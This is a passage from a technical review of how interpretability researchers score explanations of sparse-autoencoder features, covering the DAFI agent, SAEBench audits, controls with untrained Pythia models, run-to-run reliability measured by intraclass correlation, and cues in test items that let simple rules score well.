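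| Claude Code, unrestricted | Its own investigation, under basic diagnostic instructions | 94.0 | 54.8 | 4.0 | 13,296,000 |
| DAFI | All three scores | 91.4 | 66.7 | 4.0 | 758,000 |

Unrestricted Claude Code beats DAFI by 2.6 points on the input score, but DAFI beats it by 11.9 points on the output score. The input lead is weak evidence because Claude Code was tested on only 25 features and the other methods on 100. The output lead is larger but comes from the same small sample.

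DAFI's advantage over TokenChange is harder to interpret. TokenChange writes one description without score feedback. DAFI uses about 157 times as many tokens and revises for up to ten rounds, guided by the same measures that the comparison reports. Some of its lead must come from better descriptions, but some may come from selecting hypotheses by score. If an agent wrote ten equally good hypotheses and the score had a random error of ten points, the best score would be about 15 points above the average. New prompts are written for each hypothesis, which limits how closely the agent can fit any one set, but selection still favours hypotheses that score well by chance. Removing this effect would require rescoring the chosen hypothesis on evidence not used to choose it.

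The comparison with SAGE is better matched, because both agents use feedback and a similar number of tokens. DAFI leads by 13.1 points. But only the coverage half of the input score comes from SAGE's own work. The boundary half follows Ma and colleagues, so SAGE may be losing points on a standard it wasn't built to meet. DAFI's initial input descriptions, based on Neuronpedia's activating examples, already scored above SAGE at 82.1, and refinement added 9.3 points.

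A version of DAFI that used no corpus examples started at 72.7 and reached 88.5. It probes the feature with every token in the vocabulary, each in a very short prompt, much like the single-token prompts that revived dead features. This works for features that respond to particular words. Features that depend on a long passage should be harder to find this way, although the agent can change the surrounding text.

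DAFI also stores lessons from successful revisions and reuses them on other features. Among features not used to build these lessons, the share that met the pass mark on all three scores rose from 58% to 92%. Because these same scores determined which revisions were successful, the agent could have learned to explain features better or only to satisfy the tests.

*From Input to Output* includes three checks that bear on this.

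- DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote the hypotheses and acted as the main judge, so GPT-5.6 Sol judged the final ones again. It agreed on 87.1% of pass decisions for the output score and 80.4% for the functional score. GPT-5.6 Sol saw the same evidence, however, so this tests the judge's reliability and doesn't correct for selection.
- The functional score had Spearman correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the ratings of two interpretability researchers on 40 features.
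- On AxBench, the steering benchmark, DAFI chose better features than the output-score filter that Arad and colleagues proposed. This is the strongest of the three, because the agent's own scores don't include AxBench.

Among features with reliable descriptions of both inputs and outputs, the paper classifies 70.7% as having inputs and outputs that differ in meaning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two descriptions by hand and found that they were not similar for 59% of the features compared, including the 23% in which one description was a broader version of the other. The two studies define similarity differently, and both leave out features without good descriptions. But in both, a single phrase about the inputs does not describe the output for most of the features compared.

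## Comparisons of dictionaries, with untrained models as controls

Researchers also use explanation scores to decide which of two dictionaries is better. They draw a random sample of each dictionary's features, have a language model explain each feature, score the explanations, and take the mean or median. If the explainer, the scorer and the text are the same for both dictionaries, any difference in their scores should come from their features.

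### What an average leaves out

The number of features sampled limits how small a difference between dictionaries can be detected. In the 131,000-feature Gemma dictionary that Paulo and colleagues tested, the middle half of the fuzzing scores runs from 0.67 to 0.86, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.14. The mean score of 100 features then has a standard error of about 0.014, so a comparison using 100 features from each dictionary can detect a difference in mean score of about 0.04 or more.

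A larger sample reduces this error, but the mean still doesn't show how scores vary across features. A dictionary in which every feature scores 0.75 has the same mean as one in which half the features score 0.95 and half score 0.55. Someone who needs a set of trustworthy labels would prefer the second, because they could keep the labels for the features that score 0.95 and ignore the rest.

An average also counts each feature once, however often it fires. Suppose 90% of a dictionary's features are rare and score 0.80, while the other 10% are common and score 0.60. The average is 0.78. But if the common features account for 70% of all activations, the features active on a typical token average only 0.66.

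The average excludes some rare features because Paulo and colleagues' full procedure requires about 140 activating contexts per feature. As the earlier worst-case calculation showed, excluding them could determine which of the two Gemma dictionaries below ranks first.

### Dictionary size, location and neurons

Paulo and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes from two models. As a baseline, they scored the models' own neurons, counting only the 32 or 256 most active neurons on each token. The table gives median scores.

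| What they scored | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream, 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP, 262,000 features | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
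| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Autoencoder with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Random explanation | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Fuzzing and detection rank the eight dictionaries and neuron sets in the same order, apart from one tie. They agree much less on single explanations, where their rank correlation was 0.73. But most of the differences in this table are large, and even two loosely related scores would both rate dictionary features as easier to explain than neurons. The small differences are less certain. If each median comes from about 500 features, the size of the set on which Paulo and colleagues tuned their pipeline, the 0.02 lead of Llama's residual stream over its MLP on fuzzing is only about two standard errors.

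Sparsity alone doesn't explain the advantage over neurons. The Gemma dictionaries have about 40 active features on an average token, close to the 32 neurons in the sparser baseline, yet the larger dictionary scores 0.14 higher than that baseline on fuzzing.

The larger Gemma dictionary's lead over the smaller one is harder to interpret. Both have about 40 active features per token, so the average feature fires on 0.03% of tokens in the larger dictionary and 0.24% in the smaller one. Since rare features make a test with random negatives easier, some of the 0.03 or 0.04 gain may come from rarity rather than clearer features. On a different Gemma model, Puri and colleagues found the opposite effect of dictionary size with their stricter clarity measure.

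### SAEBench's interpretability score

SAEBench's interpretability score, one of its roughly ten measures, is a form of the detection test. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reports that by default the benchmark draws 1,000 random features and shows the explainer the texts that activate each one most strongly. The benchmark uses 2 million tokens of text, a fifth of the amount in Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, so a feature that fires on one token in 100,000 is active only about 20 times.

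The other measures test different properties:

- Reconstruction measures test how closely the dictionary reproduces the model's internal vectors.
- Sparse probing tests whether a few features are enough to classify texts, for example by language or profession.
- RAVEL tests whether changing some features alters one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, and leaves its other attributes alone.
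- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether switching off a few features stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether switching off the features for one class damages only the classifier for that class.

Chanin damaged a working Gemma 2 2B dictionary in two ways to see which measures would fall. One version kept the encoder, which determines when each feature fires, but shuffled the decoder, giving each feature another feature's direction. The other had random weights and a threshold that kept the number of active features per token the same. The table gives the mean of three runs, with 200 features per run for the interpretability score.

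| Dictionary | Interpretability | Sparse probing | RAVEL | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.697 | 0.208 |
| Shuffled directions | 0.790 | 0.857 | 0.290 | −0.002 |
| Random weights | 0.694 | 0.744 | 0.291 | −0.002 |

Shuffling the directions among the dictionary's features left the interpretability score unchanged, because the score depends only on when features fire. Fuzzing, detection and simulation can't detect the change either. But steering with a feature from the shuffled dictionary would produce the effect of an unrelated one, and scores on RAVEL and SCR, which alter features and observe the result, both fell sharply.

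The dictionary with random weights scores 0.694 for interpretability, far above the 0.5 that guessing gives on a balanced test. Chanin doesn't explain why this score is so high. One possible cause is that the score is the share of predictions that are correct, so if most of the held-out texts don't activate the feature, a scorer that rejects nearly everything will be right most of the time. Whatever the cause, the useful range of the score is narrow. A trained dictionary scores about 0.10 higher than one with random weights, so a difference of 0.02 between two trained dictionaries is a fifth of that range.

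Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found cases in which the interpretability score and other measures ranked different dictionaries higher. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25, 50 or 500 million of a model's internal vectors and chose the smaller sets in two ways. Random sampling preserves the natural frequency of different kinds of vectors. Farthest-point sampling repeatedly adds the vector farthest from those already chosen, which favours unusual vectors. Farthest-point sampling gave the higher interpretability score in 79% of matched comparisons, while random sampling did better on reconstruction and generally on RAVEL, SCR and TPP.

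The average score can also stay much the same while the features change. For one kind of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features from the run with 5 million vectors closely matched a feature from the run with 500 million, compared with 29% from the run with 50 million. The interpretability score varied only moderately with the amount of data, and in several settings it was higher with less data. The unmatched features may be another reasonable way to divide up the same concepts, but the average score can't show whether they are.

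### An audit of the benchmark

Chanin also tested whether SAEBench's measures agree on which dictionary is best. He trained two groups of four dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and ranked each group with every measure with enough signal to be informative.

The dictionaries in the first group differed greatly. Two were BatchTopK dictionaries, which keep a fixed average number of features active per token, and two were Matryoshka dictionaries, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones so that each can reconstruct the model's vectors alone. Each type had one version with 50 active features and one with 100. The second group contained only Matryoshka dictionaries, which differed in how many nested sizes the training sampled at each step.

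| Group | Informative measures | Average rank correlation between measures |
|---|---|---|
| Different types | 30 | 0.44 |
| Matryoshka variants | 17 | 0.08 |

With four dictionaries, two measures have a rank correlation of 0.4 if one ranks the other's top dictionary third and keeps the rest in the same order. So even for very different dictionaries, a typical pair of measures agrees only roughly. Among the Matryoshka variants, the measures hardly agree at all. Sparse probing with one feature and with ten had a correlation of −0.4, although they are versions of the same test.

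These averages include many pairs of measures from the same family, such as SCR with 10 features and SCR with 20, which probably raises them. Random error lowers them, as it lowers the correlations between scores of single explanations, and its effect is largest when the dictionaries are almost equally good, as the Matryoshka variants may be. Both averages cover all pairs of measures, so they don't show how closely the interpretability score in particular agrees with the rest.

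The interpretability score performed moderately well in the parts of the audit that examined it separately. When Chanin rescored the same 65,000-feature dictionary five times, the mean was 0.839 and the standard deviation 0.004. He calculates that two dictionaries, each scored once, must differ by at least

2.78 × √2 × 0.004 ≈ 0.016

for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. Here 2.78 is the multiplier for a standard deviation estimated from only five runs. A 16,000-feature dictionary from the same layer scored 0.820, so its gap of 0.019 only just passes.

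Differences between dictionaries also have to exceed the fluctuations within a single training run. For the four dictionaries of different types, Chanin divided the spread between dictionaries by the spread between checkpoints of the same dictionary. This ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, 5.4 to 6.6 for the best version of sparse probing, and 1.8 for the interpretability score. He says that when the ratio is this low, picking a winner from one checkpoint is roughly a coin flip. That seems too pessimistic for a ratio of 1.8. If the differences and the fluctuations are both normally distributed, comparing single checkpoints would rank a random pair of dictionaries correctly about 84% of the time.

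The result is weaker for the Matryoshka variants, which are closer to the small changes that developers usually compare. Chanin trained each variant with three random seeds. The variant accounted for 16% of the variance in the interpretability score, compared with 11% for the seed and 72% for fluctuations between checkpoints. Pure noise would give the variant a share above 10% only about 2% of the time, so the score probably contains some real information about these dictionaries. The score ranked the variants fairly consistently across seeds (average rank correlation 0.67), but one seed gave a different top variant from the other two.

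A higher score on any of these tests doesn't establish that a dictionary is better. Chanin checked sparse probing, SCR and TPP against artificial data with known features, where he could measure how well each dictionary had recovered them. He couldn't do this for the interpretability score, because artificial features have no text to describe. Based on these checks, he advised against using SCR and TPP at all. The evidence for random sampling in the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues therefore comes mainly from reconstruction and RAVEL.

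### Dictionaries from untrained language models

A high average might seem to show that a dictionary has found concepts that the language model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training autoencoders on language models that had learned nothing. They used the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each model:

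- the ordinary trained model
- a model with every weight replaced by random noise that has the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix
- the same randomised model, but with the trained vectors for reading tokens in and predicting them
- the model at step 0, before any training
- a control in which the trained model receives a fresh random vector each time a token occurs, so that no token has a consistent representation

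On each version, they trained autoencoders for several layers, with 32 active features per token and 64 times as many features as the internal vector has dimensions. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B explained these features and then scored the explanations by fuzzing and detection, with both scores reported as AUROC.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing results of the trained and randomised versions overlap, while the control is near chance. Detection gave similar results. The randomised versions of the smallest Pythia model scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and randomised versions narrowed as the models grew. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that interpretability scores could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

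With 100 features per autoencoder, a comparison at a single layer could miss a difference of about 0.04, but a gap as large as the one between dictionary features and neurons in Gemma would have been obvious. Heap and colleagues obtained similar results when they used ten times as much training data for two of the models, and when they tried other dictionary sizes and sparsity levels for a third.

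### Why random networks produce explainable features

If a token always enters a random network as the same vector, the random layers will usually turn it into similar vectors, and an autoencoder can learn a feature for it. Heap and colleagues show two such features from the model at step 0, one that fires on "trainers" and one that fires on "papers", and a feature from a randomised model that fires on "tasks".

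They suggest that random layers preserve sparse structure that is already in the input. Suppose each input vector x combines a few active concepts z, whose directions are the columns of a matrix D, with a little noise ε. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

x = Dz + ε, so Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The multiplication leaves the same few concepts active and changes only their directions, from D to WD, so an autoencoder could find them as easily as before. Real layers also include nonlinear steps, which might make the output sparser than the input. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network, autoencoders needed fewer active features to reconstruct the outputs than to reconstruct the inputs. Heap and colleagues don't decide between the two explanations.

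The features of trained and random models do differ, but in a way that the average score doesn't reflect. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activation across tokens:

H = −Σ p(t) · log₂ p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in the texts shown to the explainer. A feature that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained model, entropy rises from layer to layer, as we would expect if later features respond to more abstract patterns. In the randomised models, entropy is generally low and doesn't rise this way.

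The relation between entropy and the fuzzing score also differs. In the randomised models, features that respond to many tokens tend to have worse explanations. This tendency is weaker in the trained model, which also contains features that respond to many tokens and still have good explanations. These features are the best candidates for learned concepts, but an average score gives them no more weight than features for single words.

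Fuzzing and detection are right to give high scores to features of the randomised models when those features have simple descriptions. A feature that fires on "trainers" has one, and a score that measures how well a description predicts activation should be high. But a high average score is not evidence that the model learned the concept. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average score doesn't show that autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more.

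The explanations aren't always good. For a feature that fires on "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", the explainer's description was nouns for people or entities with authority over something. For a feature that fires on "lat", it was common nouns, proper nouns or adjectives "found in various contexts". Such a vague label might still help a fuzzing scorer if the wrongly marked words are ones like "the".

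The average score also seems insensitive to how much of the model a dictionary captures. Heap and colleagues trained a very small dictionary on the one-billion-parameter model, with four active features per token. It reconstructed the model's internal vectors clearly worse than the standard dictionary did, but its interpretability scores were similar.

### Two controls with opposite results

The row for random weights in Paulo and colleagues' comparison is for an untrained autoencoder applied to a trained language model. Heap and colleagues' control was instead an autoencoder trained on a randomised language model.

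| Control | Language model | Autoencoder | Result on input-based scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Trained | Random weights | Fuzzing 0.55 and detection 0.54, against 0.76 and 0.74 for a trained dictionary |
| Chanin | Trained | Random weights, same number of active features | 0.694, against 0.790 |
| Heap and colleagues, randomised models | Random weights | Trained | Similar to the trained model in many settings |
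| Heap and colleagues, noise control | Trained, but with random input vectors | Trained | Near chance |

Input-based scores therefore distinguish a trained autoencoder from an untrained one, but often fail to distinguish a trained language model from an untrained one. A high average score is good evidence that the autoencoder has found consistent patterns in its input, but weak evidence that training the language model created them, because random layers can give about the same average.

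The evidence on untrained autoencoders is mixed. Chanin cites Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who report that random-feature baselines match trained dictionaries on interpretability scores, sparse probing and causal editing. Results from such controls may depend on which parts of the autoencoder are random and how its features are allowed to fire.

Paulo and colleagues showed that intervention scores separate learned features from random directions in a trained model. Heap and colleagues tested only input-based scores, so their study doesn't show whether intervention scores would separate a trained language model from a random one. They probably would, because a random model doesn't write meaningful text in which a scorer could recognise a concept. But the difference in scores would mostly reflect the random model's inability to write, which is obvious without a dictionary.

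Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with randomised models. The simplest method would be to subtract the random model's average score from the trained model's, but this would penalise the trained model for its legitimate single-word features. Counting the features that have both high entropy and a high score would be a better test for abstract features. Entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction, though, because a feature that fires on eight unrelated tokens has the same entropy as one that fires on eight words for sadness.

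### Evaluating dictionaries without explanations

A dictionary's average score also depends on the explainer, the prompt and the choice of examples. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* removes these influences with two tests that don't require a written description of each feature.

In each trial of intruder detection, a person or language model sees five texts of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature and have the active tokens marked. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one, and has randomly chosen tokens marked. Picking the intruder at random gives 20% accuracy. The four activating texts come from the same tenth of the activation range, and the feature's score is the average accuracy over the tenths.

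On 105 features from SmolLM2, a small open model, people were right 64% of the time on average and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. A third of the features scored over 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. People generally scored higher than the language model, which suggests the model wasn't relying on patterns that people can't see.

The other test, example embedding, takes less compute. It works like embedding scoring but uses activating texts in place of the explanation, and measures whether a new activating text is closer to them than to non-activating texts.

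The table gives the Pearson correlation between each test's results and the explanation-based scores on three sets of features. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input.

| Features | Intruder and fuzzing | Intruder and detection | Embedding and fuzzing | Embedding and detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 autoencoders, 105 features | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
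| Gemma 2 9B autoencoder, 50 features | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Pythia 160M transcoder, 230 features | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

Both tests agree better with fuzzing than with detection on all three sets, probably because they also show which tokens are marked. Example embedding may correlate highly with fuzzing partly because its embedding model was fine-tuned on features that already scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. Without fine-tuning, on a similar set of SmolLM2 features, its correlation was only 0.50 with fuzzing, and 0.42 instead of 0.78 with human intruder detection.

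The study compares scores feature by feature and doesn't rank dictionaries, so it can't show whether the tests would rank them in the same order as explanation-based averages. Two scores could rank the features within each dictionary almost identically and still rank the dictionaries differently. For example, if a larger dictionary had more specific features that were harder to put into words, its average fuzzing score could be lower than a smaller dictionary's even if their average intruder scores were the same.

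The tests would probably also fail to distinguish a trained language model from a random one. For the feature that fires on "trainers" at step 0, the intruder would be the only text without that word marked, so almost anyone could find it.

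## Repeat measurements and audits of the test data

Most of the comparisons so far rest on a single run, with one corpus, one sample of texts and one explanation per feature. If a second run gave the same features quite different scores, part of the disagreement between scores would be noise. Scores can also be high and consistent across runs whether or not the explanations are good, if the way researchers build the test gives away the answers.

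### Changing one part of the pipeline at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues measured the noise by scoring the same features several times with simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They used a dictionary of 16,384 features for Pythia-160M and one of 65,536 that they trained themselves for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. Each experiment covered up to about 250 features and varied one part of the pipeline:

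- the corpus, which was the Pile (the mixed text collection that both dictionaries learned from), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or GitHub code
- the draw, which was one of five random samples of ten texts from the 100 that activate a feature most strongly
- the explainer, which was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording, which was the original explanation or one of three paraphrases

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The explainer writes a new explanation from each sample, so a new draw changes both the explanation and the texts.

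They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features measures how much a feature's score changes from run to run. Suppose the features' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 0.10, and each feature's score varies around its own average with a standard deviation of 0.10. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is then 0.5, so half of the variance in any one set of scores comes from lasting differences between features. Van der Ben and colleagues count an ICC below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate and anything higher as good.

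| What varied | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Corpus | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Draw | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Explainer | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
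| Paraphrase | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation hardly changes its simulation or detection score, so those scores depend more on its meaning than on its exact words. Changing the corpus or drawing a new sample makes every intraclass correlation (ICC) poor.

A low ICC across corpora can arise because each corpus shows a different part of what a feature responds to. For one Pythia feature, the explainer described bacterial species when given text from the Pile, diseases when given Wikipedia and computer viruses when given GitHub code. The feature seems to respond to infection in a broad sense. Van der Ben and colleagues argue that noise must also contribute, because scores disagree even between the Pile and C4, which are both general text.

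The draw is an arbitrary choice, so there is no such reason for it to change the results. On Pythia, two draws had, on average, fewer than one of their ten highest-scoring features in common for simulation, detection and purity, and about two for fuzzing. By comparison, two wordings of the explanations had about nine of the ten in common for detection.

The choice of texts can change a score even if the explanation stays the same. For another Pythia feature, the explainer wrote "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions" from three of the five draws. The simulation scores for those draws were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. Checking that two runs produce similar explanations therefore does not establish that their scores are similar.

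### Why the simulation scores moved together

Van der Ben and colleagues emphasise that average scores look stable while scores for individual features change. But their averages for the five draws are stable for detection and not for simulation or purity.

| Average score | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
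| Simulation, Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Purity, Pythia | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Purity, Apertus | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Detection, Pythia | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The two models share no features, yet their average simulation scores rise and fall together. Something the pipeline repeats for both models probably shifts every feature's score at once. It could be the random seed, which may pick texts of the same rank from each feature's 100 strongest.

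This shift also explains the negative ICCs, because the version of the ICC used for draws counts a shift common to all features as variation within features. Removing the shift, using the reported averages and standard deviations, raises simulation's ICC on Pythia from −0.02 to about 0.12. Purity's rises to about the same value. Both are still poor, but they don't support describing the simulation rankings as "less consistent than chance".

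The simulation test may also differ from OpenAI's. The score is supposed to be a correlation over tokens, but in the prompt they print, van der Ben and colleagues ask the scorer for one number per text. If the score is computed from ten such numbers, its standard error would be about 0.3, enough to produce much of the variation for the algebra feature. These results are therefore weak evidence about the reliability of token-by-token simulation.

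### A different kind of fuzzing

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing is unreliable under every change and that researchers should not rely on it alone. Their fuzzing test and sampling both differ from those of Paulo and colleagues.

| | Van der Ben and colleagues | Paulo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text searched for activations | 320,000 tokens | 10 million tokens |
| Texts shown to the explainer | Up to 10, from the strongest | 40, usually from the whole activation range |
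| Texts in the detection test | Up to 10 activating, 10 not | 100 activating, 100 not |
| Wrongly marked words in fuzzing | In activating texts | In non-activating texts |
| Scorer | Gemini Flash | Llama 3.1 70B |
| Typical fuzzing score | About 0.55 on Pythia, 0.52 on Apertus | 0.76 |

EleutherAI found that scorers often accept nearly everything when activating texts have the wrong marks. Scores close to 0.5 fit that pattern. If almost every feature scores about 0.55, features have few lasting differences, so the ICC is low even if the noise is small. In the draw experiment on Pythia, the standard deviation of fuzzing scores across features was only about 0.045.

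So this conclusion applies to this version of fuzzing with this scorer. Even in this setup, fuzzing had the highest ICC of the four scores when only the draw changed.

Because the corpus was small, only 130 of the 264 Apertus features with at least one activating text in some corpus had ten such texts, so the explainer and the scorer often had fewer examples than the design required.

### Pipeline choices against dictionary types

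Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in scores comes from each part of the pipeline and how much from the type of dictionary. The table gives the percentages for Pythia.

| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | Dictionary type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
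| Purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The results for Apertus are similar, except that the dictionary type accounts for 15% of the variation in detection and paraphrasing for 57% of the variation in fuzzing. Some figures in the paper's text differ from its table. For example, the effect of the draw on simulation is 59% in the text and 50% in the table. The percentages add up to about 100 with no entry for the features themselves, so they are shares of the variation from these five sources only.

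These shares overstate the problem when comparing averages. If each feature's score has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the errors are independent, the average over 250 features has a standard deviation of only about 0.02 (0.3/√250). Averaging does not remove a shift that affects every feature at once, such as the one in the simulation scores.

The effect of the dictionary type also depends on the score. Van der Ben and colleagues measured it with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On Pythia, the Matryoshka dictionary scored below a standard sparse autoencoder on simulation (d = −0.44), but the two were almost equal on fuzzing (0.01) and close on purity (−0.10). Detection and simulation rank the dictionaries differently by average score.

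| Dictionary | Pythia, simulation | Pythia, detection | Apertus, simulation | Apertus, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Standard | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

On each model, the dictionary with the lowest simulation score has the highest detection score. The detection differences are only about two standard errors on Pythia but are large on Apertus. Van der Ben and colleagues describe all the effects on Apertus as small, yet their averages and standard deviations imply an effect size (d) of about 0.7 between BatchTopK and Matryoshka on detection. That also doesn't fit their general conclusion that the dictionary type hardly matters.

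These comparisons used one corpus and one draw, so they don't show whether the reversals would recur in a repeat measurement. When two dictionaries are scored on the same draw, it may shift both scores by a similar amount. Dictionaries from different papers would not share this shift, and the simulation average can move by about 0.65 between draws, roughly four times the largest gap between dictionaries in the table.

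### How noise lowers a correlation

Noise lowers the correlation between two scores, and their ICCs show by how much. Suppose each score is a feature's stable value plus an independent random error. The errors increase the variance of each score but add nothing to the covariance between them, so

observed correlation = true correlation × √(ρ₁ × ρ₂)

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores, which the ICC estimates. With the Pythia values for redrawn examples, 0.18 for detection and 0.35 for fuzzing, the factor is √(0.18 × 0.35) = 0.25. Even if the two scores measured exactly the same thing, their correlation would be only 0.25.

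Paulo and colleagues observed a correlation of 0.73 between detection and fuzzing. Dividing by 0.25 to correct for unreliability would give a true correlation of 2.9. Correlations can't exceed 1, so the reliabilities from one study can't apply directly to the other.

Paulo and colleagues used ten times as many test texts per feature. Averaging n runs, each with reliability ρ, gives a reliability of nρ/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). If the larger test is treated as ten runs, the reliability is 0.69 for detection and 0.84 for fuzzing, so detection and fuzzing scores could have a correlation of up to 0.76 if they measured the same thing.

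The errors are also not independent. Paulo and colleagues computed both scores from the same explanation with the same scorer, on contexts drawn from the same set. A set with unusually easy negatives would raise both scores. If the errors have a correlation of c, the formula gains a second term:

c × √((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₂))

With reliabilities of 0.18 and 0.35, this term is 0.73c. Two scores with no true relation but identical errors would therefore have a correlation of 0.73, which is the observed value. Errors that large and similar are unlikely with 200 contexts, but shared errors can raise a correlation as easily as independent errors can lower it.

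Finally, the studies treat the explanation differently. In the experiment by van der Ben and colleagues, each new draw produces a new explanation, and any change in its quality counts as error. In the correlation table, the explanations themselves are ranked, so the scores should detect differences in their quality.

For these reasons, we can't correct the correlation table with reliabilities from another pipeline. The 0.44 correlation between simulation and detection may understate their agreement because of noise or overstate it because of shared errors. To tell, we would need repeat runs of the same pipeline, with the two scores computed on separate contexts.

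*C²R* varied the scorer, which Van der Ben and colleagues did not, by replacing GPT-5 mini with GPT-5 in a detection-style test with 15 texts per feature. The correlation between the two models' scores was 0.81 to 0.94, depending on how the dictionary had been trained. Changing the scorer had about as much effect as rewording the explanation, and much less than a new draw. However, both models scored the same explanations and texts, so their scores shared any errors from those sources.

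### Test items that give the answer away

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* looks for cues in the test items that would let a simple rule score well without using the explanation or the meaning of the text. It covers Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs, the current version of EleutherAI's pipeline, SAEBench's detection texts and OpenAI's simulation data. The table gives balanced accuracy for the fuzzing rows and average correlation for the simulation row.

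| Test data | Rule | Rule's score | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, 500 GPT-2 Small features | Accept if the centre token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, the same features | Accept unless the number of marks is the one used for wrong examples | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, 12 Gemma 2 2B features | The same mark-count rule | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| EleutherAI's pipeline, 50 features | Accept unless the 25th token has a mark | 0.978 | – |
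| OpenAI, 400 neurons | Predict activity on the first five excerpts only | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The first rule works because of how Neuronpedia cuts its texts. For GPT-2 Small, each activating example is a 17-token window around the feature's strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of cases. Correct marks therefore almost always include the ninth token. The marks on wrong examples fall elsewhere because the sampler restarts from the same random seed each time and picks the same positions. In a simulation on these windows, a rule that predicts activity only on the ninth token gets an average correlation of 0.73.

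The mark-count cue exists because the threshold for marking a token, 30% of the text's highest activation, applies only to correct examples. In wrong examples, the number of marks is the average number of tokens on which the feature is active at all, rounded up. If a feature is active on 3.2 tokens on average but only two tokens in a correct example reach the threshold, that example has two marks and a wrong one has four. In the GPT-2 runs, correct examples had an average of 1.9 marks and wrong ones had 3.6.

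The cue is different in EleutherAI's current pipeline. By default, the pipeline no longer centres the windows, but it always marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in a wrong example, while only 4.3% of correct examples have a mark there. It also uses the same seed to draw examples for the explainer and the scorer, so 10 of the 50 test examples for each feature were also shown to the explainer. SAEBench centres its windows but shows them without marks, so a rule based on marks can't be used there.

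In the OpenAI data, the cue is the order of the excerpts, with each neuron's five most strongly activating excerpts listed first. Predicting activity on every token of those five beat GPT-4's simulator on 287 of 400 neurons. GPT-4 did not see the order, so it could not have used this cue. The comparison shows how much of the score a predictor can get by knowing which excerpts activate the neuron strongly, without locating any active token.

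### How far a rule about marks can go

The advantage of such rules has a limit. If a rule uses only the marks, its balanced accuracy can be at most

½ × (1 + TV)

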